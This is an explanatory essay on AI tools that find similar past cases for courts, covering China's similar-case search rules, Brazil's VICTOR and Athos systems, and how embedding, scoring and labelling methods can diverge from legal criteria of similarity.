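# Explaining learned similarity judgements in judicial decision-support systems

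## Similar cases in law, and the tools courts use to find them

A judicial decision-support system is software that gives judges and court staff information for decisions they make themselves. One common kind finds past cases that resemble the current one and lists, ranks or groups them. Court databases have long allowed searches by keyword or by article of a statute. Newer systems use machine learning to find patterns in the texts of earlier cases, and use those patterns to compute how similar two cases are. A similarity judgement is the tool's output that two cases are alike, expressed as a score, a rank or a shared category.

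The legal criteria of similarity are the respects in which a law, a court rule or a doctrine requires two cases to be alike before a court treats them alike. A learned similarity score does not necessarily follow these criteria. Two judgments can share most of their wording but differ on the one point that decides them, or they can raise the same legal question in entirely different words. Anyone relying on a similarity judgement therefore needs to know which features of the two texts produced it and whether those features have any legal weight.

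### Why courts compare cases

The most general reason for courts to consider similar cases is equal treatment. If two tenants bring the same claim on the same facts and only one wins, the other has a grievance, even if each judgment looks defensible on its own. Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, go further by making a higher court's ruling on a point of law binding on lower courts when that point comes up again. Lawyers there therefore spend much of their effort arguing that an earlier case is or is not like the present one.

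Workload is another reason to look for similar cases, and in some courts it is the pressing one. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (Superior Tribunal de Justiça, STJ), the last instance for disputes about federal statutes, received more than 508,000 cases in 2025 and decided more than 781,000, according to the STJ's *Relatório de Gestão do Exercício de 2025* (2026). Many appeals to such a court raise the same question. Answering it once and applying the answer to the other appeals saves time and keeps the decisions consistent.

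Brazil's 2004 constitutional reform aimed both to promote equal treatment and to reduce the courts' workload. It allowed the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, STF) to issue binding precedents, *súmulas vinculantes*, which are short statements of law that lower courts and the public administration must follow. Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court*, list the conditions for issuing one: courts or public bodies must currently disagree on the matter, the disagreement must threaten serious legal uncertainty, and the same question must be generating large numbers of cases. The precedents seem to have fallen short of the workload goal. For the five heavily cited precedents in the study, the yearly number of Supreme Court decisions citing each one kept growing after publication, instead of rising and then falling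 as one would expect.

A judge must apply a binding precedent or show that the present case differs in some way that matters. Judges also consult other earlier decisions for consistency, and may depart from these without committing an error of law, though they may still owe the parties an explanation. If a search tool misses one of these decisions, the judge is less well informed, but missing a binding precedent can lead the judge to decide the case wrongly.

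### China's written criteria

China offers the clearest example of a court rule that defines a similar case. China has a civil-law system and precedents generally do not bind its judges, but on 27 July 2020 the Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued Guiding Opinions on searching for similar cases, effective 31 July, to make judgments more consistent across the country. *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, reproduces the Chinese definition in Article 1 and translates the criteria as "basic facts, disputed points, issues of law, etc." The earlier judgment must also have taken legal effect, which a database can check from its records without a model.

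The judge in charge of a case has to search when:

- someone has proposed sending the case to the court's meeting of specialised judges or to its adjudication committee;
- the relevant principles of adjudication are unclear or conflict with one another;
- the court president or a division head, using a supervisory power, demands a search;
- other circumstances call for one.

The 2020 rule requires a search only in some cases. In those cases, the judge is responsible for the accuracy of the search and records the platform and method in a report kept in the case file. The judge can search by keyword, statute article or related case. If the judge puts the results in the trial report, the parties and their lawyers cannot see them, because trial reports are confidential. A party that wants to test the search has to submit cases of its own and see how the court responds.

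The Guiding Opinions also rank the sources. A note by the Library of Congress, *China* (2020), gives the order:

1. guiding cases, which the SPC selects and issues;
2. the SPC's typical (model) cases and its judgments;
3. reference cases and judgments from the provincial high courts;
4. judgments of the next higher court and of the court that is running the search.

Except for guiding cases, judges give preference to cases from the last three years. Once a judge finds a similar case at one level, the judge need not search the levels below. A tool that ranks results by resemblance alone will put a local judgment with nearly identical wording above a guiding case on the same point, although the guiding case should come first. A false match near the top of the ranking can waste the judge's time and also appear to end the duty to keep searching.

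The legal effect of a case also depends on its rank. Courts should "refer to" a guiding case (*canzhao*) unless it conflicts with later legislation or a later judicial interpretation. Judges may consider other cases (*cankao*). When a party relies on a guiding case, the court must state in its written reasons whether it referred to that case, and why. For any other case, the court may reply in the judgment or by other means. Supreme People's Court Monitor suspected that most judges would reply orally to reduce their risk under the rules that hold them responsible for their decisions. Even a guiding case does not work like a common-law precedent. According to the Library of Congress, a court quotes it as a contributing reason for the decision but does not cite it as the legal basis.

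The duty to search became much broader in 2024. On 7 May the SPC released working procedures for the People's Court Case Database, a curated collection of reference cases. In the excerpts that National Law Review (2024) translated, Article 19 requires courts at all levels to search the database when they hear a case, and does not limit this duty to particular types of case. Under Article 21, judges may draw on the reasoning of a similar case but may not use it as the basis of the judgment. If a party or a prosecutor cites a case from the database, the court must respond in its written reasons. Article 22 makes judges' use of the database part of how the quality of their work is evaluated. National Law Review summarises these rules as a duty to rule in alignment with the database. That seems to go further than Article 21 does, although judges who expect to be evaluated may notice little difference.

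The database also changes the task for a search tool. A tool that searches millions of ordinary judgments has to rank many near-duplicates. The database generally holds no more than two reference cases on any specific legal issue, so a tool searching it mainly has to recognise which issue the pending case raises.

### "And", "or" and "etc."

Article 1 leaves open how its three criteria combine, although it looks like a specification that a developer could implement. Supreme People's Court Monitor lists the criteria without a conjunction, which an English reader will probably take to mean that cases must match on all three. The Library of Congress summary has "basic facts, focal points of the dispute, or issues regarding the application of law", so a match on any one is enough. The Chinese sentence does not settle the matter, because it separates the items with the Chinese list comma and ends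 the list with 等, roughly "and so on", which can close a list or leave it open.

Two disputes over private loans can have similar basic facts but different disputed points and legal questions. For example, two lenders might each sue a friend over money sent by bank transfer and never returned. One borrower claims that the money was a gift, while the other admits the loan but argues that the lender sued too late. These cases count as similar if a match on any one of the three criteria is enough, but not if all three must match.

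If each of the three criteria is answered yes or no, a pair of cases can have eight combinations of answers. Under the "and" reading, only a match on all three counts as similar, while the "or" reading includes seven combinations, all but a match on none. The two readings therefore give different results for six of the eight combinations. These six are probably the most common in practice, since few pairs of cases match completely and a search seldom returns pairs with nothing in common. The "etc." adds a further difficulty, because a court could treat an unlisted criterion as decisive and still be within the rule.

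Neither strict reading seems attractive as law. Taken literally, "or" would make any two contract disputes under the same statute article similar, and "and" would leave many judges with nothing to consult. A human judge can decide whether an earlier case is close enough for the purpose without committing to a formula. A developer has to commit to one, because people must label pairs of cases as similar or not before a model can learn from them. If their instructions do not fix the reading, two careful lawyers will label the loan cases in opposite ways while both follow Article 1. Someone also has to set the score above which the tool reports a match. Whoever writes those instructions and sets that threshold is interpreting the rule, even if no one at the court notices, so it seems better for the court to make that choice openly and write it down.

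### Brazil's defined questions

Brazil's highest courts instead define a question first and then identify the appeals that raise it. A party that brings an extraordinary appeal, the route to the STF on constitutional grounds, must show "general repercussion", meaning that the constitutional question matters economically, politically, socially or legally beyond the interests of the two sides. The 2004 constitutional amendment that created binding precedents also introduced this requirement. When the STF accepts that a question meets the requirement, it gives the question a number and a fixed wording, and the question is then called a theme.

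Theme 1457 is a recent example. It concerns the date from which the SELIC rate, Brazil's benchmark interest rate, applies to court-ordered debts under a 2021 constitutional amendment, according to *Boletim NUGEPNAC 57* (2026), a bulletin of the TRF2, one of Brazil's federal regional courts. In a decision published on 21 May 2026, the STF unanimously recognised general repercussion, and a majority left the merits for a later hearing of the full court.

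Here the legal criterion of similarity is the theme's question, as the court worded it. The basic facts hardly matter. A pensioner and a building firm, each with a judgment debt to collect, both fall under Theme 1457 if they dispute that starting date, but two pensioners with near-identical histories do not both fall under it if only one of them disputes the date. A developer in Brazil therefore does not have to work out how to combine three criteria, but each theme has its own criterion, and the list of themes keeps growing.

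The STJ has a parallel procedure for federal statutes, the repetitive appeals (*recursos repetitivos*). The court picks a few appeals that represent a recurring question, and lower courts suspend other cases that raise it. The STJ then decides the question for all of them, and its answer binds judges and courts in analogous cases. BMA (2026), a Brazilian law firm, counted 16 new general repercussion matters at the STF and 39 themes decided under the repetitive procedure at the STJ in the first half of 2026.

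### Model, training, retraining

In machine learning, a model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It turns an input, such as the text of an appeal, into an output, such as a theme number or a similarity score. To train a model, developers start with arbitrary values for these numbers, run the model on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The right answers attached to the examples are called labels, and a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories is called a classifier.

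Tinarrage and colleagues applied the procedure to 29,743 Supreme Court decisions that cite a binding precedent, using the citation as the label. They trained several classifiers to recognise, from the rest of the text, which precedent a decision concerned. They then ran the classifiers on 634,068 decisions, most of which cite no binding precedent, to find earlier cases on the same subjects. They could measure errors directly on the labelled decisions, but they checked the results on the others by reading documents, because no one had recorded the right answers. A court that installs a similarity tool usually has the same problem, because the developer's test results come from labelled examples and the incoming cases have no labels.

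They also found that a more elaborate model does not necessarily work better. Classifiers built on TF-IDF, a decades-old method that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document but rare in the collection, did slightly better on the usual measures than two neural networks, LSTM and Longformer. But the neural networks picked up some important legal events that TF-IDF missed.

Retraining means running the training process again, usually with newer examples or more of them. A classifier has categories only for the themes in its training examples, so a classifier trained for Brazil's STF in December 2025 would have had no category for an appeal on any of the 16 matters from the first half of 2026. Retraining adds the new categories, but it also changes the numbers on which every other output depends. Two old cases that the tool previously rated as similar may then be rated as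 different, even though neither file has changed.

### VICTOR at the Supreme Court

VICTOR is the STF's tool for matching appeals to themes. The University of Brasília built it with help from the court's staff, under a 2018 cooperation agreement. In a 2025 dissertation on the system, Coelho writes that the main motive was a staff shortage, since someone still had to read each appeal to see whether it belonged to a known theme, even though the general repercussion filter was meant to reduce the court's load.

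The program takes five types of document from the case file: the first-instance judgment, the appellate judgment, the extraordinary appeal, the further appeal that a party files when the court below refuses to send the extraordinary appeal up, and procedural orders. It first identifies and processes these texts, which reach the STF from courts with different electronic filing systems. It then tests whether the case belongs to one of a selected set of themes and suggests a theme. The project began with the themes that had come up most often between 2016 and 2018, so it did not cover appeals on rare themes at first.

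Going by the inputs and outputs that Coelho sets out, VICTOR compares a new appeal with questions that the judges have already decided matter. Some descriptions overstate its role by implying that it assesses whether an appeal has general repercussion. It cannot recognise an important question that nobody has raised before.

People at the court check the suggestions, but accounts are vague about who does this. *Victor*, a catalogue entry from the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), mentions court officials in one sentence and judges in another. The difference matters because an official who confirms hundreds of suggestions a week is doing a different job from a judge who looks at one appeal. IRCAI also reports that an analysis takes about five seconds, but it gives no error rate. Without one, the speed is a poor guide to how much time a court saves, because that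 depends on how much checking each suggestion still needs.

It is uncertain whether VICTOR is still running in 2026. In a dissertation on the STF's AI projects from 2017 to 2025, Macedo describes VICTOR as the first in a series of tools, followed by two more predictive tools, VitórIA and RAFA 2030, and finally MARIA, a generative tool for drafting judicial texts. This history does not establish that staff still rely on VICTOR.

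### Athos at the Superior Court of Justice

Athos, which the STJ has used since 2019, groups cases without needing a list of themes. *Projeto Athos* (Figueiredo, 2022) describes in unusual detail how it was built. The design came from the master's thesis of Amilar Martins, a court employee. The team trained it on 328,732 of the court's collegiate decisions from 2015 to 2017, a period chosen only because those texts were immediately available.

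Before training, the team simplified the texts. They put everything in lower case, made plurals singular, and removed accents, digits, punctuation, anything in brackets and a long list of common words, including adverbs and conjunctions. They then joined words that tend to occur together, so that "devido processo legal" (due process of law) became a single term. Figueiredo prints a sample decision before and after cleaning. In the original summary, partiality was "não comprovada" (not proven). Cleaning removed the "não", leaving "parcialidade comprovada" (partiality proven). Removing digits also reduced a reference to a numbered article of a statute to the word "article".

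This may do little harm for Athos's purpose, because two appeals that dispute whether an official was biased probably belong in the same group whichever way the lower court ruled. Athos also has an ordinary text search, which may make up for part of the loss. The same simplification would be a serious defect in a tool that had to distinguish cases with opposite findings, or cases under neighbouring articles of one code.

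The model uses Doc2Vec, a method that needs no labels. During training, it processed each document 1,000 times and adjusted its numbers according to which words occur in which contexts. Each document becomes a point in a 300-dimensional space, and documents whose points lie close together count as similar. The first inputs were the lower-court decisions under appeal and the appeal petitions. The team later found that the model also worked adequately on habeas corpus petitions and the STJ's own decisions. By 2022 the system held 8.6 million documents from 2.3 million cases.

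The STJ's unit for managing precedents uses these groups to spot recurring questions that might deserve a new repetitive theme. The court's judicial secretariat uses them to find incoming cases that raise a question already decided, or awaiting decision, under an existing theme.

Proposals for a new theme go through several stages of human review. Staff of the precedents unit and the case-law secretariat examine the group and select representative cases. The president of the court's precedents committee, who is a judge, then formulates the legal question. The federal prosecution service gives an opinion, the committee's president reviews the file again, and a reporting judge has sixty working days to put the proposal to the competent panel, which decides whether to take it up. An accidental grouping of unrelated appeals is unlikely to survive this process. But the process can't catch a recurring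 question that Athos never grouped, because review begins only once a group exists.

The performance figures Figueiredo reports are counts of the groups, controversies and themes that came out of Athos in 2020 and 2021, and of how often staff used each function. These counts show that people used Athos, but they do not measure what share of the cases in a group belonged there or how many cases the tool left out.

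It is unclear whether Athos is still in use. An undated BMA page lists it as in use, but the more recent evidence comes from committee minutes that do not mention it by name. At a meeting on 3 December 2025, the STJ's AI office described the limitations of "the grouper currently available" and outlined a new model that would sort cases more precisely (STJ, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética*, 2025). STJ minutes from January 2026 record a plan to add decisions by single judges to the underlying data, for a total of about 30 million documents, to improve the grouping suggestions that judges' chambers receive. In May, according to the STJ minutes, the committee was still discussing the need to automate grouping by theme and was worried that identical claims were going to different judges. By August, according to the minutes, new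 machines were already at work on an "intelligent search" of the court's holdings. The criticised grouper is most likely Athos or a system derived from it, and a replacement is probably on the way, though the minutes do not confirm either point.

### Three uses with different consequences

Tools that affect a case in quite different ways can use the same similarity score. An error rate that is harmless in one tool can be unacceptable in another, so a court can learn little about one use of the score from tests of another.

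The mildest use of these tools is to suggest cases for the judge to read and assess. An irrelevant suggestion wastes a few minutes, but leaving out a relevant case is more serious because the judge has no way to notice that it is missing. Under the Chinese ranking, a judge who accepts a wrong match among the guiding cases may also stop searching and miss the right one.

Grouping appeals for common treatment affects the parties directly. If a court wrongly places an appeal under a theme, the appeal may wait months for a ruling on a question it does not raise, and may then be decided by that ruling. The litigant harmed never saw the similarity judgement and may not know that a tool was involved, which is one argument for legal duties of explanation and audit. If a court misses a match, the appeal goes ahead on its own and may end differently from thousands of identical ones, which is the unequal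 treatment that themes exist to prevent. Athos is used both to propose new themes and to match incoming appeals to existing ones, and the matches get less scrutiny. A proposed theme has to get past a committee president, prosecutors and a panel of judges, while a match depends on the care of whoever confirms it.

Some tools warn a judge when a draft judgment departs from similar cases, but the warning does not show how the tool judged similarity. IRCAI mentions such tools, which present judges with earlier sentences in similar cases so that they can avoid extremes. Suppose a judge drafts a sentence of fourteen months for a theft with violence, and the tool shows that sentences in similar cases cluster around eight. The value of that comparison depends on which cases the tool counted as similar. If most of them were thefts without violence, fourteen months may be ordinary for a theft with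 violence. How far judges defer to such warnings is an empirical question, but the warning arrives after the judge has reached a view and leaves the judge to justify it. To answer it properly, the judge has to look at the comparison cases and ask why the tool chose them.

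## How a model learns to score two cases as similar

A similarity tool has to reduce two long texts to one number. It cuts each judgment to a size the model can handle, encodes it, scores it against other cases and ranks the results. Some tools then apply a threshold. Researchers have measured these stages mostly on public datasets of Chinese, Korean, Taiwanese and Indian judgments. Tools used in courts may perform better or worse on their own cases.

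### From judgment to ranked list

Most models accept only a limited length of text, and judgments are long. *LeCaRDv2* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) reports that documents in *LeCaRD* (2021), a dataset of Chinese criminal cases that legal experts labelled for similarity, average 8,275 characters. A model also usually has to compare a query that contains only the facts, because no one has decided the pending case yet, with candidates that are complete judgments.

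The crude way to handle a long text is truncation, which keeps the beginning and drops the rest. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-View Similar Case Retrieval Dataset*, tested a model on Chinese loan disputes and limited each text to a length of 600 because their hardware had too little memory. The findings of fact alone averaged about 790 words. If the findings came first, truncation usually removed the court's opinion, which contains the disputed points.

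Splitting a long case into segments keeps all of its text. *Enhancing Legal Case Retrieval via Scaling High-quality Synthetic Query-Candidate Pairs* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits long candidates this way, scores each segment against the query and keeps the highest score. A case can therefore rank high because of one closely matching passage, whatever the rest of it is about. One of the models in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Relevance Judgments in Legal Case Retrieval* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2024) overlaps neighbouring segments by half, so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one segment.

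An encoder, the part of the model that turns a text into a list of numbers, then processes each piece. Its output is an embedding. To score two embeddings a and b, tools commonly use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds up the results. The length of a, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from -1 to 1.

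Ranking sorts the candidates by score. That is enough for a tool that only suggests reading, but one that groups appeals or warns a judge also needs a threshold above which two cases count as similar. The formula doesn't determine this threshold, and a cosine of 0.8 can mean a near-duplicate in one model and a loose resemblance in another, so the developer has to set it by looking at labelled pairs.

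### An invented example

Suppose an encoder produced just three numbers per case, and that they stood for the setting, the charge and the self-defence issue. Here are three invented assault cases:

| Case | Facts | Setting | Charge | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (pending) | bar fight, defendant pleads self-defence | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | bar fight, no self-defence | 3 | 2 | -1 |
| C | farm dispute, defendant pleads self-defence | 0 | 2 | 1 |

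The dot product of Q and B is 9 + 4 - 1 = 12. Both embeddings have length √14, so their cosine is 12/14, or 0.86. For Q and C, the dot product is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 and the lengths are √14 and √5, which gives a cosine of 0.60. The tool ranks B first, although only C shares Q's disputed issue, because the encoder gave the setting larger numbers than the plea.

The dimensions of a real embedding are not named after legal issues. Athos, the Brazilian tool, uses 300 dimensions. An encoder may spread a single legal issue over many dimensions or fail to record it at all, so nobody can find a self-defence number in an embedding and see that it is too small.

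### Ways of scoring a pair

The oldest methods, such as TF-IDF, score the words themselves, without an embedding. BM25, which is closely related to TF-IDF, adds an amount to the score for each query word that occurs in the candidate. This amount is larger for rare words, grows more slowly with each repetition and is adjusted for the candidate's length. BM25 needs no labels, and anyone can list the words that produced a score. But if one court writes "dismissed" and another "terminated", BM25 doesn't count the words as a match.

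Paired encoders process each case separately and compare the two embeddings. A court can encode its archive in advance, so a search needs only one new encoding and many quick cosine calculations. But the encoder compresses each case without information about the other, so it can lose a detail that matters only for that comparison.

Li and colleagues tested both approaches on LeCaRDv2, the successor to LeCaRD. Among the first hundred results, BM25 found about 61% of the relevant cases, and the best trained paired encoder found about 42%. Among the first thousand, BM25 found 70% and the encoder 82%. Encoders seem to find cases that use different words but rank many of them too low. BM25's scores may be inflated, because it helped select the cases that the experts graded. Gao and colleagues trained an encoder on far more data, about 100,000 pairs, and it outperformed BM25 at the top of the list.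 On LeCaRD, 56% of its first five results were relevant, compared with 45% for BM25.

Some models read both cases together, as one input, and output a probability that they are similar. This lets the model compare passages in one case directly with passages in the other. However, it has to run again for every pair, so in a large archive it is practical only for reordering a short list produced by a faster method. Evidence on quality is mixed. In the loan-dispute test, where texts were cut off at 600, only 28% of the first five results from Lawformer, a model pre-trained on Chinese legal texts, were relevant, against 80% for TF-IDF. Li and colleagues suspect that the truncation hurt Lawformer's performance. Lawformer also had only 80 queries to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about joint reading in general. *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval*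 (Liu, Tan and Liu, 2026) reports that a much larger model of this type came first among six systems on 40 hard queries.

A large language model can also compare the two cases in words. Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, extract the material facts of each case, derive the legal facts from them, and then compare the cases on each. Each prompt included examples worked out by lawyers. Agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is complete agreement), was 0.67 for legal facts and 0.62 for material facts. Without the guidance on extracting and comparing facts, it fell to 0.26 and 0.19. The unguided model would sometimes call the theft of a car and the theft of a wallet unrelated because a car is unlike a wallet. Newer models may need less guidance, but this experiment could not test that.

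Asking a language model about every pair in an archive is expensive, since the candidates in LeCaRD alone can form more than 50 million pairs. The team had a smaller model rank 200,000 of them, passed the top 50,000 to the language model, and used its answers as labels to train ordinary retrieval models.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training adjusts an encoder so that pairs labelled similar get a high cosine similarity and other pairs a low one. Gao and colleagues feed the encoder batches of N pairs, each made up of a query and a matching case. Each query's own match is its positive example, and the matches of the other N - 1 queries are its negatives. With their batch size of 128, each query has up to 127 negatives, and no lawyer has checked that they are dissimilar to the query.

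The usual loss for this set-up, for one query, is:

L = -log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ) ) ]

- L is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
- s⁺ is the cosine of the query and its positive.
- sⱼ⁻ is the cosine of the query and the j-th negative, and Σⱼ adds up the terms for all the negatives.
- exp is the exponential function and log the natural logarithm.
- τ, the temperature, is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The smaller it is, the more a given difference in cosine counts.

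The fraction lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, as the positive scores further above the negatives.

In the invented cases, again with τ = 0.1, if B is labelled as similar to Q and C as the negative, the loss is 0.07 and training has almost nothing to correct. If C is labelled as similar and B as the negative, the loss is 2.67, and training will alter the encoder to move C closer to Q and B further away. Making the self-defence number five times as large in every case, for example, would do this, giving a cosine of 0.87 for Q and C and -0.32 for Q and B. The three texts are the same under either label, so the encoder can learn what counts as similar only from the labels and from whatever it acquired in earlier training.

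Coarse labels therefore do not determine how the encoder makes finer distinctions. If "similar" means "same charge", B and C are both positives for Q, and the labels do not train the encoder to rank C higher.

A related problem arises when two cases under the same charge happen to fall in the same batch and become each other's negatives. Gao and colleagues remove such negatives by setting their cosine to minus infinity, which makes their term in the sum zero. The share of relevant cases in the first five results on LeCaRD rose from 52.0% to 56.3%. The drawback is that training never pushes apart two cases with the same charge, even when they differ on the point a court would have to decide.

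The loss also rewards accidental overlap. To build the training pairs, the team had a language model summarise a case and used the summary as a query for that case. About 30% of the summaries still contained names, places or dates, so the encoder could have matched a summary to its case through a shared name. The team replaced these details with random equivalents before training.

A label need not be a plain yes or no. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CaseEncoder*, give each positive pair a weight w for how similar it is in law, and use a loss that takes the weight into account:

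L = log [ 1 + Σⱼ exp(γ·aⱼ·(nⱼ - Δₙ)) × Σᵢ exp(-γ·bᵢ·(pᵢ - Δₚ)) ]

Here pᵢ is the cosine of the i-th positive pair and nⱼ that of the j-th negative pair. The loss measures the positive and negative cosines against the margins Δₚ and Δₙ respectively, and γ sets the overall scale. aⱼ and bᵢ control how strongly training adjusts each pair. For a negative pair, aⱼ is nⱼ - Oₙ, or zero if that is below zero, where Oₙ is the target for negatives. For a positive pair, bᵢ is the distance between pᵢ and e^(wᵢ-1) × Oₚ, where Oₚ is the target for a pair of full weight. A pair with a lower weight therefore has a lower target, and partly similar cases end up a moderate distance apart.

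### Labels taken from the record

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often train models on proxy labels. These are signals already in the record, such as a citation or a shared charge, that developers use in place of a lawyer's judgement of similarity.

Citations are a suitable signal of similarity in common-law systems. In COLIEE, a competition that uses Canadian cases, an earlier case counts as relevant if the query case cites it. Two cases can also count as similar because they cite the same precedents (bibliographic coupling) or because later cases cite them both (co-citation). *Methods for Computing Legal Document Similarity* (Bhattacharya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) compared these measures with experts' scores from 0 to 10 for 47 pairs of Indian Supreme Court cases. The correlation was 0.44 for coupling and only 0.21 for co-citation. Doc2Vec, the method behind Athos, reached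 0.61 on the full text, and the best combination of text and citations reached 0.63. With only 47 pairs, the difference between 0.61 and 0.63 means little. Citations are also sparse, and a court may cite a case to explain why it does not apply. Chinese judgments lack such citations, so these measures are of little use there.

Statute articles are more widely available. In *Labeling Case Similarity based on Co-Citation of Legal Articles in Judgment Documents*, Liu, Wu and Yu (2025) labelled the similarity of 2,886 Taiwanese labour judgments by comparing the articles they cite. They reasoned that a judge who cites an article has in effect recorded what the dispute was about. They start from the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared articles divided by the sum of the number each case cites. If each case cites four articles and they share two, the score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.5.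 Two cases that cite only the same single article score a perfect 1. To correct for this, they multiply the score by the number of shared articles divided by a chosen minimum. With a minimum of three, both scores fall to 0.33.

In a test of the labels, a model could predict them to a useful degree from the parties' claims and the disputed points. This shows a link between the labels and the disputes, but not that labour lawyers would call the same pairs similar.

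A shared article can also be very weak evidence that two cases are similar. The most cited provision in the Taiwanese data is Article 2 of the Labor Standards Law, which defines who is a labourer. LeCaRDv2 used shared articles to find candidate cases but gave common provisions less weight. Each shared article adds log(|D|/f) to the score, where |D| is the number of cases in the collection and f is the number that cite the article, so an article that every case cites adds log 1 = 0.

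Even one article can cover very different conduct. China's dangerous-driving provision applies to racing, drunk driving, overloaded or speeding school buses and passenger vehicles, and the transport of hazardous chemicals. CaseEncoder splits it into seven branches and compares each judgment's reasoning with every branch to produce a branch profile. The weight w of a pair is the share of the first case's articles that the second case also cites, multiplied by the closest match between their branch profiles on any shared article. The weight therefore depends on which case comes first. If one case cites two articles and the other cites the same two plus eight more, the share is 100% when the case with two articles comes first and 20% when the case with ten does.

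Gao and colleagues also used the outcome. For most queries, they chose a different case as the positive example, one with the same main articles and with secondary articles and a prison term as close as possible. The encoder therefore learns similarity partly from past sentences. If a judge used such a tool to check a planned sentence against comparable cases, those cases could make sentencing look more uniform than it is.

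### Key circumstances and key elements

LeCaRD's legal team asked experts to judge relevance by whether two cases match in their key circumstances and in their key elements. Key circumstances are the significant facts of a case, and key elements are their legal abstraction, tied to what the statute requires. If someone picks a quarrel on a pretext and beats the other person, the pretext and the grade of the injury are circumstances, while "arbitrary assault" and "causing minor injury" are elements. A pair scores 0 if neither matches, 1 if only the circumstances match, 2 if only the elements match and 3 if both do, so matching elements count for more than matching circumstances. The dataset has 107 queries with 100 candidates each, and experts graded 30 candidates per query.

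The scores for the invented cases still depend on what the annotator counts as a key element. An annotator who includes the self-defence plea would give Q and B a 1 and Q and C a 2. One who counts only the elements of the charge would give Q and B a 3 and still give Q and C a 2, which reverses the order.

LeCaRDv2 enlarged the set to 800 queries and 55,192 candidates, and its experts grade each pair on three aspects:

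- characterization, which keeps LeCaRD's circumstances and elements;
- penalty, which covers how the offender committed the crime and personal matters such as age, previous convictions and surrender;
- procedure, which covers disputes such as whether to exclude illegally obtained evidence.

They then give an overall grade at their own discretion, with no formula for combining the three. Li and colleagues say the scheme follows the Supreme People's Court's definition, although Article 1 could cover penalties only through its "etc.".

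Forty-one criminal law specialists who had passed the national legal examination did the grading, three for each task. Their kappa on the overall grade was 0.519. On the usual scale this is moderate agreement, reached after training and with written criteria, though Li and colleagues take it as a sign of high quality. The figure isn't comparable with the language model's 0.67, which concerned a narrower question on a different dataset. The final label is the average of the three grades, so where the graders disagreed, a model trained on it receives a middling number and no information about the disagreement.

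The expert labels also largely track the criminal charge. In LeCaRDv2's test set, Liu and colleagues found that 97% of pairs with the same charge were graded relevant, against 22% of pairs with different charges. They then ranked candidates only by whether they shared the query's charge, using BM25 to break ties. On a standard measure of the top ten results, this rule closed 99.2% of the gap between BM25 and the best trained system, and 84.3% on the original LeCaRD. The grading criteria give top grades only when the elements match, and elements largely determine the charge, so Liu and colleagues don't call this a hidden flaw. But with the charge held fixed, the trained system's lead over BM25 shrank from 0.103 to 0.026. A high score on LeCaRDv2 is therefore mostly evidence that a tool recognises the charge, which a judge in a criminal case normally knows before searching.

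Researchers also have to convert grades into "relevant" or "not relevant" before they can count how many relevant cases a model retrieves. *GLIER* (2026), which introduces another retrieval model, follows the common practice of counting only grade 3 as relevant in LeCaRD but grades 2 and 3 in LeCaRDv2.

The loan-dispute dataset shows how such a cut-off can settle a legal question. Its experts award up to 3 points for facts, 3 for disputed points and 2 for statute articles, and a pair counts as relevant from 7 points. Only two combinations of scores reach 7, and both require the same key facts, the same key disputed point and a shared article that affected the outcome, so the threshold amounts to the "and" reading of Article 1. The two bank-transfer loans, one disputed as a gift and the other as out of time, could score at most 5 and would count as dissimilar, although they could pass if the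 cut-off were 5.

### LEGAR BENCH's two standards

*LegalSearchLM* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) presents LEGAR BENCH, a Korean benchmark with two definitions of similarity. Under the Standard version, cases are similar if they share a charge title and, where it makes a difference, the exact provision. For example, defamation by true statements and defamation by false ones are different types, although the charge has the same name. This definition gives 411 crime types over 1.2 million cases.

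The Stricter version separates cases within one type. Five criminal lawyers listed 102 factors that might change the verdict or the sentence, such as the severity of the harm or the relationship between offender and victim, with 443 possible values. If two defendants charged with assault both plead self-defence and the court accepts only one plea, the cases no longer count as similar. GPT-4o assigned the values to each case, and a program grouped the cases that matched on as many factors as possible. The lawyers defined the criteria but did not check individual pairs, so there is no agreement rate, and Kim and colleagues concede that errors may have gone unnoticed.

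On the Standard version, SAILER, a paired encoder pre-trained on legal documents, got 62% of its first five results right, compared with 51% for BM25. On the Stricter version, BM25 led SAILER by 34% to 22%, and a general-purpose encoder fell from 48% to 1%. The researchers' own model, which generates legal elements, scored highest on both versions, but by only one point on the Stricter one. They attribute the reversal between SAILER and BM25 to compression, because an embedding loses the small facts that separate two cases under the same charge, while BM25 still matches the exact words.

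## Where learned similarity departs from the legal criteria

A similarity score can depart from the legal criteria because the embedding loses small facts. It can also depart from them because of the labels, the wording of judgments, the length of the texts, or because past cases have an outcome and the pending case does not. A single wrong match can have several of these causes. The evidence again comes mostly from research datasets, so it does not show how often a court's tool makes mistakes.

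### Labels that measure something else

Suppose a court upholds an official's refusal of a fishing licence and cites a leading judgment on how far judges should defer to officials. A refugee case cites the same judgment on the same point. If a developer uses citations as proxy labels, training moves both cases closer to the leading judgment, and therefore to each other. The citation is a real legal link, but the fishing case is of little use to a judge deciding whether the refugee was in danger.

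The dataset also treats uncited cases as dissimilar, although a judge who has found two good authorities has no reason to cite twenty more. In *LegalPincite*, a dataset of citations between judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza (2026) add that the judges may have searched EUR-Lex, the official database of EU law, and cited what came up first. If so, a model trained on those citations partly learns the ranking of an older search engine.

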